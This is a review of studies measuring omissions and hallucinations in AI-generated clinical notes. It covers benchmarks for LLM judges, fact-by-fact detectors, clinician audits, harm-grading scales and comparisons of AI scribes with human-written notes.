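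In the test, neither ROUGE nor BERTScore, both older scores, correlated significantly with the number of omissions in summaries written by GPT-4, so they are no substitute for a measure of omissions.

### Deleted text and language models

Giving a language model both texts and asking what is missing takes fewer steps than listing facts, but models made many errors on about the easiest version of this task. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) took 4,302 documents (poems, number sequences and changes to computer code), deleted about a tenth of the lines from each, and gave 14 models both versions. A simple program that compares two files would get every answer right. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71.2%, and GPT-4o had 42.0%.

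Models were far better at finding added lines than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested had an F1 of about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Their scores on deletions were 56.9% lower on average. GPT-4.1 mini found inserted lines in poems almost perfectly but scored 30.2% on deleted ones.

Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss deleted lines because of attention, the mechanism that gives weight to particular parts of the input text. An inserted line has a position that can receive weight, but a deleted line does not. To support this, they put a "missing line" marker at each gap, which raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average F1 from 66.9% to 83.3%. However, the marker also shows the model where to look, so it would probably help whatever the cause. It can't be used to check a real note, because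 placing it requires knowing where the gap is.

All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better at comparing two texts, but newer research has found related weaknesses. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 452 pictures with an essential part of the subject missing. The models noticed this 50.6% of the time on average, compared with 97.6% for people. Pictures may pose a different problem from text, since a model can rely too much on what an object normally looks like.

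*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) is closer to checking summaries. It tested how well models review lists meant to contain every acceptable answer to a question. A leading model could detect answers that didn't belong, but it proposed additions about as often when the list was complete as when answers were missing.

### A benchmark with known omissions

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether LLM judges have the same weakness when they check clinical notes. This team also wrote *One note in three*. They work at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, and they designed the detector they recommend, so they stood to gain from finding that ordinary judges fail. They have released the benchmark, the prompts and almost all of the judgements, so others can check the result.

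The test needed notes in which a known fact was certainly missing. The clinician-written notes in public collections of consultations could not serve as the answer key. Fox and colleagues audited 98 of them, from PriMock57 and ACI-BENCH, and found that every one had at least one discrepancy with its transcript that could affect the patient's care or understanding. PriMock57 notes averaged 10.7 such discrepancies and ACI-BENCH notes 7.1. One note recorded a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis. The 100% rate partly reflects a strict review standard, applied by a single language model, and PriMock57's notes are brief by design. Even so, the audit is a further reason to distrust scores such as MedCon, which compare an AI note with a clinician's.

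The team therefore built its own answer key from the transcripts:

- A language model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and three further checks looked for unsupported, trivial or missing items. On 27 consultations for which people had already written lists, it found 646 of their 650 facts.
- The model's lists averaged 42 facts against 24 in the human ones, so the team kept only facts whose absence would make a competent clinician consider the note deficient.
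- A model corrected the clinician's note until it matched the list. This became the clean note.
- The team then made a flawed twin of the clean note by removing one fact, or by adding or altering one statement.

Removing a fact from a clinical note was difficult because 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the checks. The others usually failed because some mention survived or the note no longer read naturally. The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, 298 with an omission and 202 with an added or altered statement. The main test used 495 of them, including 293 omissions. The fact is completely gone in 150 of those omissions, a fragment remains in 86, and the note still states the fact somewhere else in 57.

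### Judges that catch additions and miss omissions

Fox and colleagues tried eight versions of an LLM judge. They varied whether the prompt asked about completeness as well as faithfulness, whether the judge answered yes or no or gave a score out of ten, and whether it answered once or eight times. Their main measure was how often the judge scored the flawed note below its clean counterpart, counting a tie as half, so guessing would give 0.50.

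The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered statements and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. One version gave both notes the same score in 63% of the omission pairs.

In practice a judge sees one note, without a clean version to compare it with. The judge that did best on pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes that had an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A yes-or-no version of the judge flagged 42.3% of the notes that had an omission, but also 32.1% of the clean ones.

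Changing how the judge was asked made little difference. Using the best choice for all three settings raised the paired score only from 0.50 to 0.63. The team's own commercial judge had a line in its prompt stating that omissions were not errors, and deleting the line lowered the share of omissions it caught from 16.4% to 13.1%. An explicit instruction to report omissions raised the share to 25.6%. The judge flagged 12.1% of clean notes in all three cases. The team also used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the mistakes it produces, but the rewritten prompts did not reliably improve results on consultations that the program had not used.

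These failures apply mainly to one OpenAI GPT model answering without step-by-step reasoning. On a smaller set of pairs, letting it reason at length raised one judge's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. A Gemini model with one of the ordinary prompts flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and at most 3.6% of clean ones, almost as good as one of the special detectors described below. The gap between additions and omissions appeared in both models, so it is better supported than the claim that ordinary judges are useless for single notes.

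Doctors may not have the same trouble with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes. Hossain and colleagues argue that omissions are harder for people too, because noticing one depends on remembering the consultation. Both could be true, since checking a short message may depend less on memory than checking a note after a long visit.

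### Checking fact by fact

The two detectors that worked better both break the question "is anything missing?" into questions about particular facts. In one, a model first lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes weak items and grades the rest by severity, leaving about 38 facts per note. A third step looks for each of these facts in the note, and the detector flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

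The other detector is a single prompt that GEPA wrote. Its main instruction is to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. It did poorly until the team allowed the model to reason before answering. The model scores the note out of ten, and any score below ten counts as a flag.

| | Fact-by-fact pipeline | Single evolved prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
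| Clean notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes missing a critical fact that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the user gets | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation from the transcript | A score below ten |

Even the better of the two misses almost two thirds of the notes with an omission. A clinician may still prefer the pipeline, because they can act on "check whether the note records the clindamycin allergy" in seconds but would have to reread the whole note to act on a score of nine.

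The rule about critical facts matters because average coverage barely changes when a note omits one fact. In the benchmark, clean notes had an average coverage of 95.3%, and notes with an omission had 92.9%. Flagging notes with low coverage caught 7.6% of 131 notes with omissions. Flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6%, with the same false alarm rate and underlying verdicts. In the invented consultation, one missing fact lowers coverage by 17 points because there are only six facts. In a real consultation it might lower coverage by two or three points, so coverage is more useful for comparing products than for finding a faulty note.

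The list of facts isn't enough on its own either. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, the judge's paired score on omissions rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. Separate verdicts on each fact gave a score of 0.79.

One objection is that the pipeline resembles the method used to build the benchmark, since both use the same model to list facts from the transcript. Fox and colleagues answer that a cruder method, which used different prompts and a different model to list the facts, did about as well on pairs. They also had a doctor, who was one of the authors, review ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. The doctor agreed with the pipeline on all ten, without knowing which judgment came from which. No outside clinician has labelled the benchmark's omissions.

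The detectors also behaved differently on notes from real products. The team ran them on 261 notes from *One note in three*, of which 87 had a verified omission and 174 had no errors that the study had found. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the first group and 22.4% of the second, and the evolved prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier study missed. After the team reset its cut-off on these notes, the evolved prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions, with 5.2% false alarms, while an ordinary judge caught 29.9%, with 9.8% false alarms. This advantage is much smaller than on the benchmark. These results mean that a hospital would have to set its own cut-off using notes that people had already checked.

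Checking whether a summary covers a list of facts also needs a faithfulness check. Ranking pairs by the pipeline's coverage score did worse on added or altered statements (0.66) than any of the eight ordinary judges, because a fabricated examination doesn't lower a summary's coverage of the listed facts.

### When the fact survives in the wrong place

Both detectors failed on the 57 notes that had lost a fact from its main place but still stated it elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of them and the evolved prompt flagged four, or 7%, about the same as its false alarm rate.

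Suppose that a patient is allergic to penicillin. The allergy section of the note doesn't mention it, but the plan includes "avoid penicillin, previous rash". A checker that looks for the allergy anywhere in the note will find it and report no omission. That could be right, because someone who reads the whole note will find it too, but a pharmacist who looks only at the allergy section would miss it. In 55 of the 61 pairs in the full benchmark where a removed fact still appeared in the note, the surviving statement was under a different heading from the one removed.

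Fox and colleagues suggest measuring coverage for each section separately, so that a checker could detect an otherwise hidden omission as a misplaced fact, but they have not tested this. The method would also need a rule for which facts belong in which section, and clinicians do not all organise their notes the same way.

### Adding the missing facts back

Researchers can also use a list of facts to repair a note. Hossain and colleagues extracted medical concepts from the transcripts of their rehabilitation sessions, found those that the AI's draft lacked, and had a language model add each one, using the part of the conversation that mentioned it. In every test, this raised the share of the therapists' own claims that the notes contained, by 1.7 to 7.1 percentage points.

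The method captured about one more of the therapist's claims per note, but it added about 35 claims to each note on average to do so. An LLM judge found support in the transcript for 75% of the added claims. The rest were either fabrications or mistakes by the judge, and Hossain and colleagues could not tell which. If the judge was right, filling the gaps introduced nearly nine unsupported claims per note. The additions also made each note take much longer to check.

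The method also cannot recover information that nobody said aloud. In a vote among the five LLM judges, a majority found no support in the transcripts for 475 of the therapists' 862 claims. Therapists write down things they learn by watching, such as how a patient walks or how much help the patient needs to stand.

### Adding video

Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, tested whether a camera could supply some of this information. Ten pharmacists acted out 110 interviews about a patient's medicines. In each, one wore smart glasses that recorded video and another played the patient, using real medicine packages. The researchers used ten interviews to refine the prompts for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then tested it on the other 100, first with the video and again with the sound alone. The test had 2,160 entries to fill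 in, such as a medicine's name, its strength and how often the patient took it.

| | Video and sound | Sound only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct entries | 2,114 (98%) | 1,750 (81%) |
| Omissions | 10 | 358 |
| Wrong or invented entries | 36 | 52 |

Omissions fell sharply, but most of the drop comes from information that was printed on a box and that nobody read aloud. The medicine's strength and form accounted for 267 of the 410 errors with sound alone. Both versions scored 99% on what the medicine was for, which people usually have to say. A pharmacist wrote the answer key from the video, so leaving out a detail that was visible but unspoken counted as an omission. By the definition used for conversations, much of the improvement therefore comes from capturing more of the visit, not from summarising what people said any better.

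The comparison also favours video because Menz and colleagues refined the prompts on video recordings and reused them unchanged for audio. The interviews took place in quiet, well-lit rooms, and the packages had new labels and were always at hand, while real patients often forget to bring theirs.

The difference in wrong or invented entries could be due to chance, and these entries made up most of the errors that remained with video. The scribe recorded one patient's prawn allergy as "nil known", and a combination of dutasteride and tamsulosin, two prostate drugs, as solifenacin and tamsulosin. A person can find an empty field without replaying the interview, but would have to check the recording or the packages to discover that either of these entries was wrong.

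## Clinicians' audits of AI notes and how they grade harm

Researchers test automatic checkers against human judgement, which for medical notes usually comes from clinicians. In an audit, clinicians compare AI notes with the original conversations and count the errors. Some also grade how much harm each error could do. The work is slow, and in 2025 a team that had checked 450 notes believed its audit was the largest of its kind.

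### How an audit is run

An audit can use real or staged conversations. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) combined the two. A senior doctor edited transcripts of 11 recorded outpatient visits into clear scripts, then a researcher read the patient's part aloud and a trainee doctor read the physician's part while a commercial AI scribe listened. Staging lets a team give several products the same material and add difficulties on purpose. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, by researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration, included translators, relatives and noisy interruptions. Staged speech is still tidier than most real speech, especially when the script has been edited for clarity.

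Reviewers need something to check the notes against. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had reviewers look for support in the transcript for each sentence of the note. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, used a checklist of key facts that two clinical experts drew up for each conversation. Ha and colleagues had a transcript, detailed case notes and a doctor's note for each of their four recordings, which came from a medical exam board. In Biro and colleagues' study, the trainee doctors who had just read the script checked the drafts for mistakes.

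Whether clinicians use a checklist or check each sentence of the note affects which errors they find. As with automatic checks, a checklist exposes omissions but can miss an invented chest examination, while checking each sentence exposes inventions but can miss omissions.

Most audits use at least two reviewers per note, who settle disagreements through discussion or refer them to a senior colleague. The reviewers classify each error, and some then grade its severity.

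### Four classes of error

Biro and colleagues used the same four-class scheme that Fox and colleagues used for their three commercial scribes. The errors in the invented consultation would fall into three of these classes. The last two columns give the errors that Biro and colleagues found in 22 notes from each of two products.

| Class | Meaning | In the invented note | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
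| Omission | Key information is missing | Same-day call | 55 | 33 |
| Addition | The note includes inappropriate or irrelevant information | "Chest clear on examination" | 3 | 7 |
| Wrong output | A statement is incorrect | ECG done, bowel cancer in the patient's history | 4 | 6 |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | The text is correct but unsuitable in its context | None | 4 | 15 |
| Total | | 4 | 66 | 61 |

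The products made nearly the same number of errors, but the types differed in proportion. Product A's errors were mostly omissions, while a quarter of product B's were true material that did not belong. Overall, 31 of the 44 notes contained at least one error, and the average was 2.9 errors per note.

The "addition" class can include real but irrelevant information as well as fabricated content, so its total is not a count of fabrications. Only 10 of the 127 errors were additions. In one, the note recorded that the patient used a medicine for flare-ups, although the patient had not mentioned a recent flare-up.

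Biro and colleagues did not grade the severity of errors, so one omission, a failure to record which ear the doctor was describing, counts the same as a missing drug allergy would. The average of 2.9 errors per note therefore measures how much correction the drafts need, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the errors are.

Other audits classify the same errors differently. Asgari and colleagues use only two main classes, hallucinations and omissions, so the chest examination, the bowel cancer and the ECG would all be hallucinations. Anderson and colleagues sort errors into omissions, commissions and partly correct entries, and a planned ECG recorded as done might count as partly correct.

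### Major and minor errors

Asgari and colleagues all worked for Tortus AI, a company developing AI scribe software, when they wrote their paper. They ran 18 rounds of tests, each with 25 consultation transcripts, nearly all from the PriMock57 collection. GPT-4 wrote the notes in most rounds, and the team changed the prompt or workflow between rounds.

In one audit, 50 doctors reviewed AI notes at £5 per note. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript. They labelled any sentence in the note that the transcript didn't support as a hallucination, and any clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that was missing from the note as an omission. Errors that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected were *major*, and the rest were *minor*. A clinician with over 20 years' experience settled disagreements.

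| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Errors graded major | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm, because a larger share of hallucinations were major. That holds for a single error, but omissions were nine times as common, so the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. Eliminating every hallucination would still leave 77% of the major errors.

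The two percentages also have different denominators. The omission rate is lower because it counts every sentence in the transcript, including many greetings, repetitions and small talk that no note would include. The hallucination rate covers distortions as well as fabricated content. Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were fabrications (0.6% of note sentences) and 56 were negations, in which the note denied a clinically relevant fact. The rest mixed up unrelated topics or supplied a cause that nobody had mentioned. Hallucinations were most common in the plan, the section that colleagues are most likely to act on.

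Nor do the overall rates describe any one product. In one round, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. That round alone produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Another started from deliberately bad notes to see whether a second pass by the model could repair them, and in another, clinicians wrote the notes. The results from the best prompts were much better than the average:

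| Round of 25 notes | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts extracted first | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Early structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Same prompt with a revised style guide | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Output in fixed fields, final version | 2 | 0 | 54 |

Asgari and colleagues compare their best rounds with earlier research, which found an average of one error and four omissions in notes written by people, and conclude that a well-designed system can make fewer errors than a clinician. The comparison favors the AI because it counts only the AI's major errors but all of the human ones. With minor omissions included, the prompt with the revised style guide left out 3.4 items per note, not far below the human average of four. Notes written by the team's own clinicians contained slightly more hallucinations than the AI notes but fewer omissions. The team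 compared prompts on the same consultations it had used to improve them, so the gains might be smaller on new consultations.

A further step in the study borrowed a method from the safety assessment of medical devices. Two of the team scored the possible consequences of the errors on a scale with five levels:

- Minor: a slight injury with quick recovery, a brief upset or an inconvenience, for one patient.
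- Significant: a lasting minor injury to one patient, or a brief one to several.
- Considerable: a severe injury from which one patient should recover soon, or lasting minor injuries to several.
- Major: the death or permanent incapacity of one patient, or severe but temporary injuries to several.
- Catastrophic: the death or permanent incapacity of several patients.

They combined this with a likelihood, which ran from "very low" for errors in fewer than 1% of notes to "very high" for errors in more than 90%. The paper therefore uses "major" in two senses. The 44% of hallucinations that were major could have changed a diagnosis or treatment, but that change may be as mild as an unnecessary blood test, and most of them may not have been capable of killing anyone. The likelihood is based on how often a kind of error appears in the notes. The study did not measure how often such errors injure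 patients.

### Counting potentially harmful errors

Anderson and colleagues played recordings of 14 simulated consultations to four commercial AI scribes and one free one between December 2024 and February 2025. The recordings averaged 13 minutes and came from a training course for human scribes. A laptop played them to a phone about a foot away in a quiet room.

Professional transcribers supplied reference transcripts. The four commercial products averaged 13.9 transcript errors that could have affected the note, and about one in five of those errors did. The free product did not produce a real transcript. Across all five products, the notes omitted or got wrong 26.3% of the key facts on the checklists, an average of 16.4 errors per note. About three quarters of these errors were omissions.

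Two clinicians from the team then graded each error from 0 to 4, using a scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality that they had adapted to cover potential harm. A grade of 4 meant the error could be fatal. They averaged their grades and counted an error as potentially harmful, with a risk of moderate to severe harm, if the average was at least 2.

| Product | Key facts omitted or wrong | Potentially harmful errors per note |
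|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 2.6 |
| B | 23.2% | 1.9 |
| C | 22.1% | 1.4 |
| D | 23.3% | 3.0 |
| E (free) | 46.1% | 6.2 |

The five products averaged 3.0 potentially harmful errors per note, with a range from 0 to 21. Other articles often repeat this average, but it would be 2.2 without the free product. Only about 18% of all errors were potentially harmful, and product A, which made the fewest errors, had more harmful ones than B or C. The differences in harm among the four commercial products could be due to chance, so this is weak evidence about A, but it shows why an error count can't replace a severity grade.

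Of the thirteen errors that scored above 3, nine involved omissions and five involved medicines. Two products left out the aspirin allergy of a pregnant woman whose baby was moving less than usual. In a case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, one product omitted the doctor's observation that the patient was lethargic, and another recorded the patient as alert. The only error to score 4 was a distortion. The doctor planned to admit a patient with pneumonia and sepsis immediately and start a named antibiotic at a stated dose. The free product recorded that the doctor would consider admission and give antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection.

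Anderson and colleagues report that their two graders agreed on 98.1% of key facts, but they counted any two grades within one point of each other as agreement. Grades of 1 and 2 for the same error would count as agreement, even though 1 is low risk and 2 is moderate, and the average of 1.5 would put the error in the low-risk group. The 98.1% also covers all the facts on the checklists, most of which the notes had recorded correctly.

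The products also disagreed. All five recorded the same 36% of key facts correctly and all five failed on another 4%, but whether the other 60% were recorded correctly depended on the product. Results can vary just as much within one system. In earlier work by Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), two of whom also worked on the five-product audit, ChatGPT wrote three notes from each transcript. According to Anderson and colleagues, only 53% of the facts were correct in all three. ChatGPT has changed a great deal since, so that figure is now mainly of historical interest, but an audit that generates each note only once still can't separate a product's typical errors from chance ones.

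### Why the grades are for potential harm

Neither audit could have recorded an injury, because the patients were actors or scripts and nobody received treatment on the basis of the notes. Studies in real clinics also grade potential harm. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated each error in the notes on their own consultations from 0 to 5, by the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it.

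| Audit | Scale | What counts as serious |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | None | – |
| Asgari and colleagues | Major or minor | Could change diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected |
| Anderson and colleagues | 0 to 4 | Average grade of at least 2, meaning a risk of moderate to severe harm |
| *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* | 0 to 5 | Graded by potential harm if uncorrected |

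One reason is that the reviewers are grading drafts. An error can injure a patient only if the clinician misses it, someone later acts on it, and that action is worse for the patient than the right one. Anderson told Federal Practitioner, a medical news publication, that research had not yet examined the edited notes that go into patients' charts. Injuries are also rare, may come months later and may have several causes. *AI Scribes in Health Care* (Leung, Coristine and Benis, 2025) cites a warning that nobody systematically collects data on how many clinical errors or bad outcomes medical scribes cause.

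Grading potential harm lets a developer find a dangerous error before it reaches a patient, and it doesn't give a product a better grade because a careful doctor happened to be checking its notes. But reviewers have to imagine what would happen next. If the invented note records the ECG as done, one reviewer may picture a clinic that never books it and a patient whose dizziness comes from a dangerous heart rhythm. Another may assume that someone will notice the missing result within a day, and so grade the harm lower, even though both agree about the error.

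The harm from leaving out the advice to call the same day is similarly uncertain. The patient heard the advice, so the omission might do no harm, but it could matter if the patient rings the practice and whoever answers has only the note. A severity scale that specified who reads the note and what that person already knows would probably produce more consistent grades.

### Scoring the whole note

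Some audits rate the quality of the whole note instead of listing its errors. The usual instrument is the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, or PDQI-9, which dates from 2012 and which its developers validated on notes that doctors wrote when admitting patients to hospital. Reviewers rate nine qualities from 1 to 5, so the total runs from 9 to 45. For AI scribes, researchers often use a modified version with ten qualities and a maximum of 50. Foo, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation*, list them as follows:

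- accurate, thorough, useful and organised
- comprehensible, succinct, synthesised (the note reflects an understanding of the patient) and internally consistent
- free from hallucination and free from bias, the two additions, while "up-to-date" from the original is dropped

All ten scores count equally, so good organisation can offset a dangerous error. If a reviewer gives the invented note 2 each for accuracy and freedom from hallucination, 3 each for thoroughness and usefulness, 4 for synthesis and 5 for everything else, the total is 39 out of 50. That is a respectable score, even though the note includes an examination and a test that never took place and attributes someone else's cancer to the patient.

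In April 2026, Reddy and colleagues published the best-known comparison using this instrument in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They gave audio recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. The clinicians included physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers (University of Washington, *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians*, 2026). According to NEJM Clinician, six reviewers scored each note without knowing who or what had written it. Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026), a reposted news report, gives the average scores for each case.

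| Case | Added difficulty | Clinicians | AI scribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 |
| Chest pain | Patient and clinician in masks | 42.2 | 34.8 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse | None | 38.4 | 32.8 |
| Pharmacy visit | Patient's accent | 39.6 | 36.3 |
| New patient | Both speakers' accents | 41.8 | 38.7 |

The clinicians' notes scored higher than the AI notes in every case and on all ten qualities, although the differences in the two cases with accents were small enough to be due to chance. The gap was widest for thoroughness (1.2 points out of 5), organisation (1.1) and usefulness (1.0), and it was 0.9 for freedom from hallucination.

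More than half of the total gap came from the noisy back pain recording. The AI notes were an average of 8.6 points behind across the five cases, and 4.9 points behind without that one. The clinicians still scored higher, but by much less than the 23-point gap in the headlines. They also wrote from a recording without the usual pressures of the working day, an advantage they would not have in a clinic. Contract terms prevented Reddy and colleagues from interpreting the results for particular vendors, so hospitals can't use the study to choose between them.

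Foo and colleagues got the opposite ranking. Two Australian GPs ran four simulated consultations with actors and typed their own notes, while four commercial scribes listened. Three other GPs watched the videos and rated all 20 notes without knowing their source. The GPs' notes averaged 38 out of 50 and the scribes' between 40 and 45, though the difference was not statistically significant. The working conditions may explain part of the contrast with Reddy and colleagues' study, since these doctors had a patient in front of them. Another part comes from the raters:

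| Average score | GPs' notes | Four AI scribes |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 27 | 32 to 44 |
| Rater 2 | 46 | 46 to 48 or 49 |
| Rater 3 | 40 | 40 to 46 |

Rater 1's and rater 2's scores for the same four human-written notes were 19 points apart. Without rater 1, the GPs' average deficit falls from 5.6 points to 2.1. Foo and colleagues suspect that raters favoured notes written in a style like their own.

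### How far raters agree

Foo and colleagues measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the notes rather than from the raters or chance. It is 1 when raters agree perfectly. For the average of their three raters, it was 0.88 for thoroughness and 0.75 for accuracy, but 0.30 for freedom from hallucination and about zero for freedom from bias. By the standard formula, it would be only about 0.12 for a single GP judging hallucination, so one GP's score on this item would be very weak evidence about the note.

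Foo and colleagues cite an earlier study of scribes' notes in an emergency department, in which raters using the original PDQI-9 also agreed poorly, so the two added items are not the only problem. Those items may be especially hard to score, though, because a rater has to turn a fairly definite question (did anyone say this?) into a mark out of five. One rater may give a note with a single invented phrase a 4, and another may give it a 1.

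Large gaps can be real despite this much disagreement among raters. Reddy and colleagues had six raters per note, and no plausible mix of harsh and lenient raters would produce a 23-point gap. Differences of two or three points between products are much less certain.

There is some evidence in favour of the PDQI-9. Anderson and colleagues scored their notes with the original version, and it ranked the five products almost the same way as the number of potentially harmful errors did, with only A and D changing places. The percentage of wrong or missing facts matched the harm ranking less well, since it put A first and the PDQI-9 put it fourth. The PDQI-9's close match could easily be luck, because there were only five products and one was clearly worse than the rest.

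Suki, which sells an AI scribe, has argued in a white paper that PDQI-9 is the wrong tool for AI notes. Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows* describes the company's test of 84 pairs of notes, in which reviewers disagreed about what counts as a hallucination and rated accuracy unreliably. Suki's chief medical officer, Kevin Wang, gives the example of a note that might record tuberculosis as either latent or treated and resolved. The two require different medication decisions, but a reviewer rating organisation and concision would score both notes the same.

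The white paper concludes that newer instruments also have low reliability, including PDSQI-9, a version of PDQI-9 adapted for summaries written by language models. Suki recommends checking notes sentence by sentence for specific errors, as Asgari and colleagues did. The company plans to publish its own rubric, so it has an interest in finding fault with existing ones, but Foo and colleagues' independent figures support its criticism.

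### Hallucinations in doctors' notes

An error rate for AI notes is hard to interpret without a rate for human notes from the same reviewers. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) reports both. This is also a vendor's study, in which a team at Suki tested the company's own product. It used recordings of 97 real visits in five specialties from October 2024. The team screened 930 visits, but only 126 met its conditions, which excluded very poor audio, languages other than English and anything that could identify the patient.

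For each visit, Suki's software and a specialist each wrote a note from the same recording and transcript. Two clinicians from the same field then reviewed both notes, which were labeled only "Model 1" and "Model 2". They rated each note on a modified PDQI-9 and marked yes or no for whether it contained a hallucination.

| | Physicians' notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination present | 20% | 31% |
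| Average quality score, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.20 |
| Reviewers who preferred it | 39% | 47% |

The software's 31% looks much worse on its own than next to the physicians' 20%. The physicians' rate also indicates how strict the reviewers were. Foo and colleagues found that raters marked down GPs' notes for reasonable inferences. One GP had recorded a high body mass index when only the patient's weight had come up, and another had listed a liver function test after saying "let's get some blood tests done". Most doctors would not call these inventions, but nothing in the conversations directly supported them.

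This explanation only partly fits Palm and colleagues' study. A GP who saw the patient can write down something true that nobody said. The specialists at Suki had never met the patients, so their unsupported statements were either inferences or mistakes. There was also only one specialist per field, so the 20% reflects the habits of five people, and another five might have had a rate of 10% or 30%.

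The AI notes were more thorough and less succinct than the physicians' notes, which gave them more chances for error. The difference per statement might therefore be smaller than 11 points. Palm and colleagues did not grade severity, so one group's hallucinations may also have been more dangerous than the other's.

Their reviewers agreed closely on whether a note contained a hallucination, scoring 0.94 on an index that compares the spread of their answers with that of random answers. That is hard to reconcile with the disagreement that the same company reports in its white paper. The index doesn't account for most notes having no hallucination, so it can be higher than a kappa calculated from the same answers. Reviewers may also agree more easily on a yes-or-no question than on a score. These reviewers more often preferred the AI notes, even though they had found more hallucinations in that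 group.

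## Why published error rates differ so much

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. Asgari and colleagues found the lowest rate. Some of the variation comes from differences in software quality, but much of it depends on which denominator the researchers used and how strictly their reviewers judged.

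### Sentences, facts, cases and notes

Asgari and colleagues' 1.47% error rate is a share of sentences, while other audits count errors per key fact, per case or per note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* is one of the few studies of notes from real clinics. In it, 31 physicians checked 356 of their own AI notes and found omissions in 18% of them and hallucinations in 11.5%, according to Medical Economics (2026).

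| Study | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentence in the note | 1.47% hallucinated |
| Anderson and colleagues | Key fact on a checklist | 26.3% omitted or wrong |
| Kernberg and colleagues | Case | 23.6 errors |
| Biro and colleagues | Note | 2.9 errors |
| *Quality of Clinical Notes* | Note | 18% with an omission, 11.5% with a hallucination |
| Palm and colleagues | Note | 31% with a hallucination |
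| Fox and colleagues | Note | 31.3% with at least one verified error |

Converting a rate per sentence into a rate per note requires the length of the note. If a share p of sentences contains an error, and errors occur independently, the share of n-sentence notes with at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At an error rate of 1.47% per sentence, 26% of 20-sentence notes and 52% of 50-sentence notes would contain at least one error. Asgari and colleagues' notes averaged 29 sentences, and 35% of notes that long would contain an error. The lowest published rate could therefore describe notes about as faulty as those with the 31% rate in the table.

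But errors tend to cluster, as invented speech does, so they affect fewer notes than the formula predicts. In Asgari and colleagues' study, one round of 25 notes contained 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Treating that round separately lowers the estimated share of affected notes from 35% to about 31%, and any clustering within rounds would lower it further.

Error rates depend on the severity of the errors counted as well as the unit. Medical Economics also reports that 94.7% of the 356 notes had no significant errors. A vendor could accurately report either omissions in 18% of these notes or significant errors in about 5%.

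### A census of three commercial scribes

*One note in three*, which Fox and colleagues published in August 2026, measured the effect of the reviewers as well as the scribes. The team ran 142 consultations through three commercial products, which it calls Scribes A, B and C, and collected 565 notes. The consultations were 57 mock UK general practice appointments from PriMock57, 45 simulated US outpatient visits from ACI-BENCH, and 40 scripts that the team had written. Scribe A received written transcripts and produced two notes per consultation in different formats. Scribes B and C received audio and produced one note per consultation.

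Language models did almost all of the checking:

1. Claude Opus 5 read each note against its transcript twelve times, eleven times for one known type of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors.
2. The same model rated their importance. The team dropped those it rated low, which left 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 separately tried to refute each remaining error.
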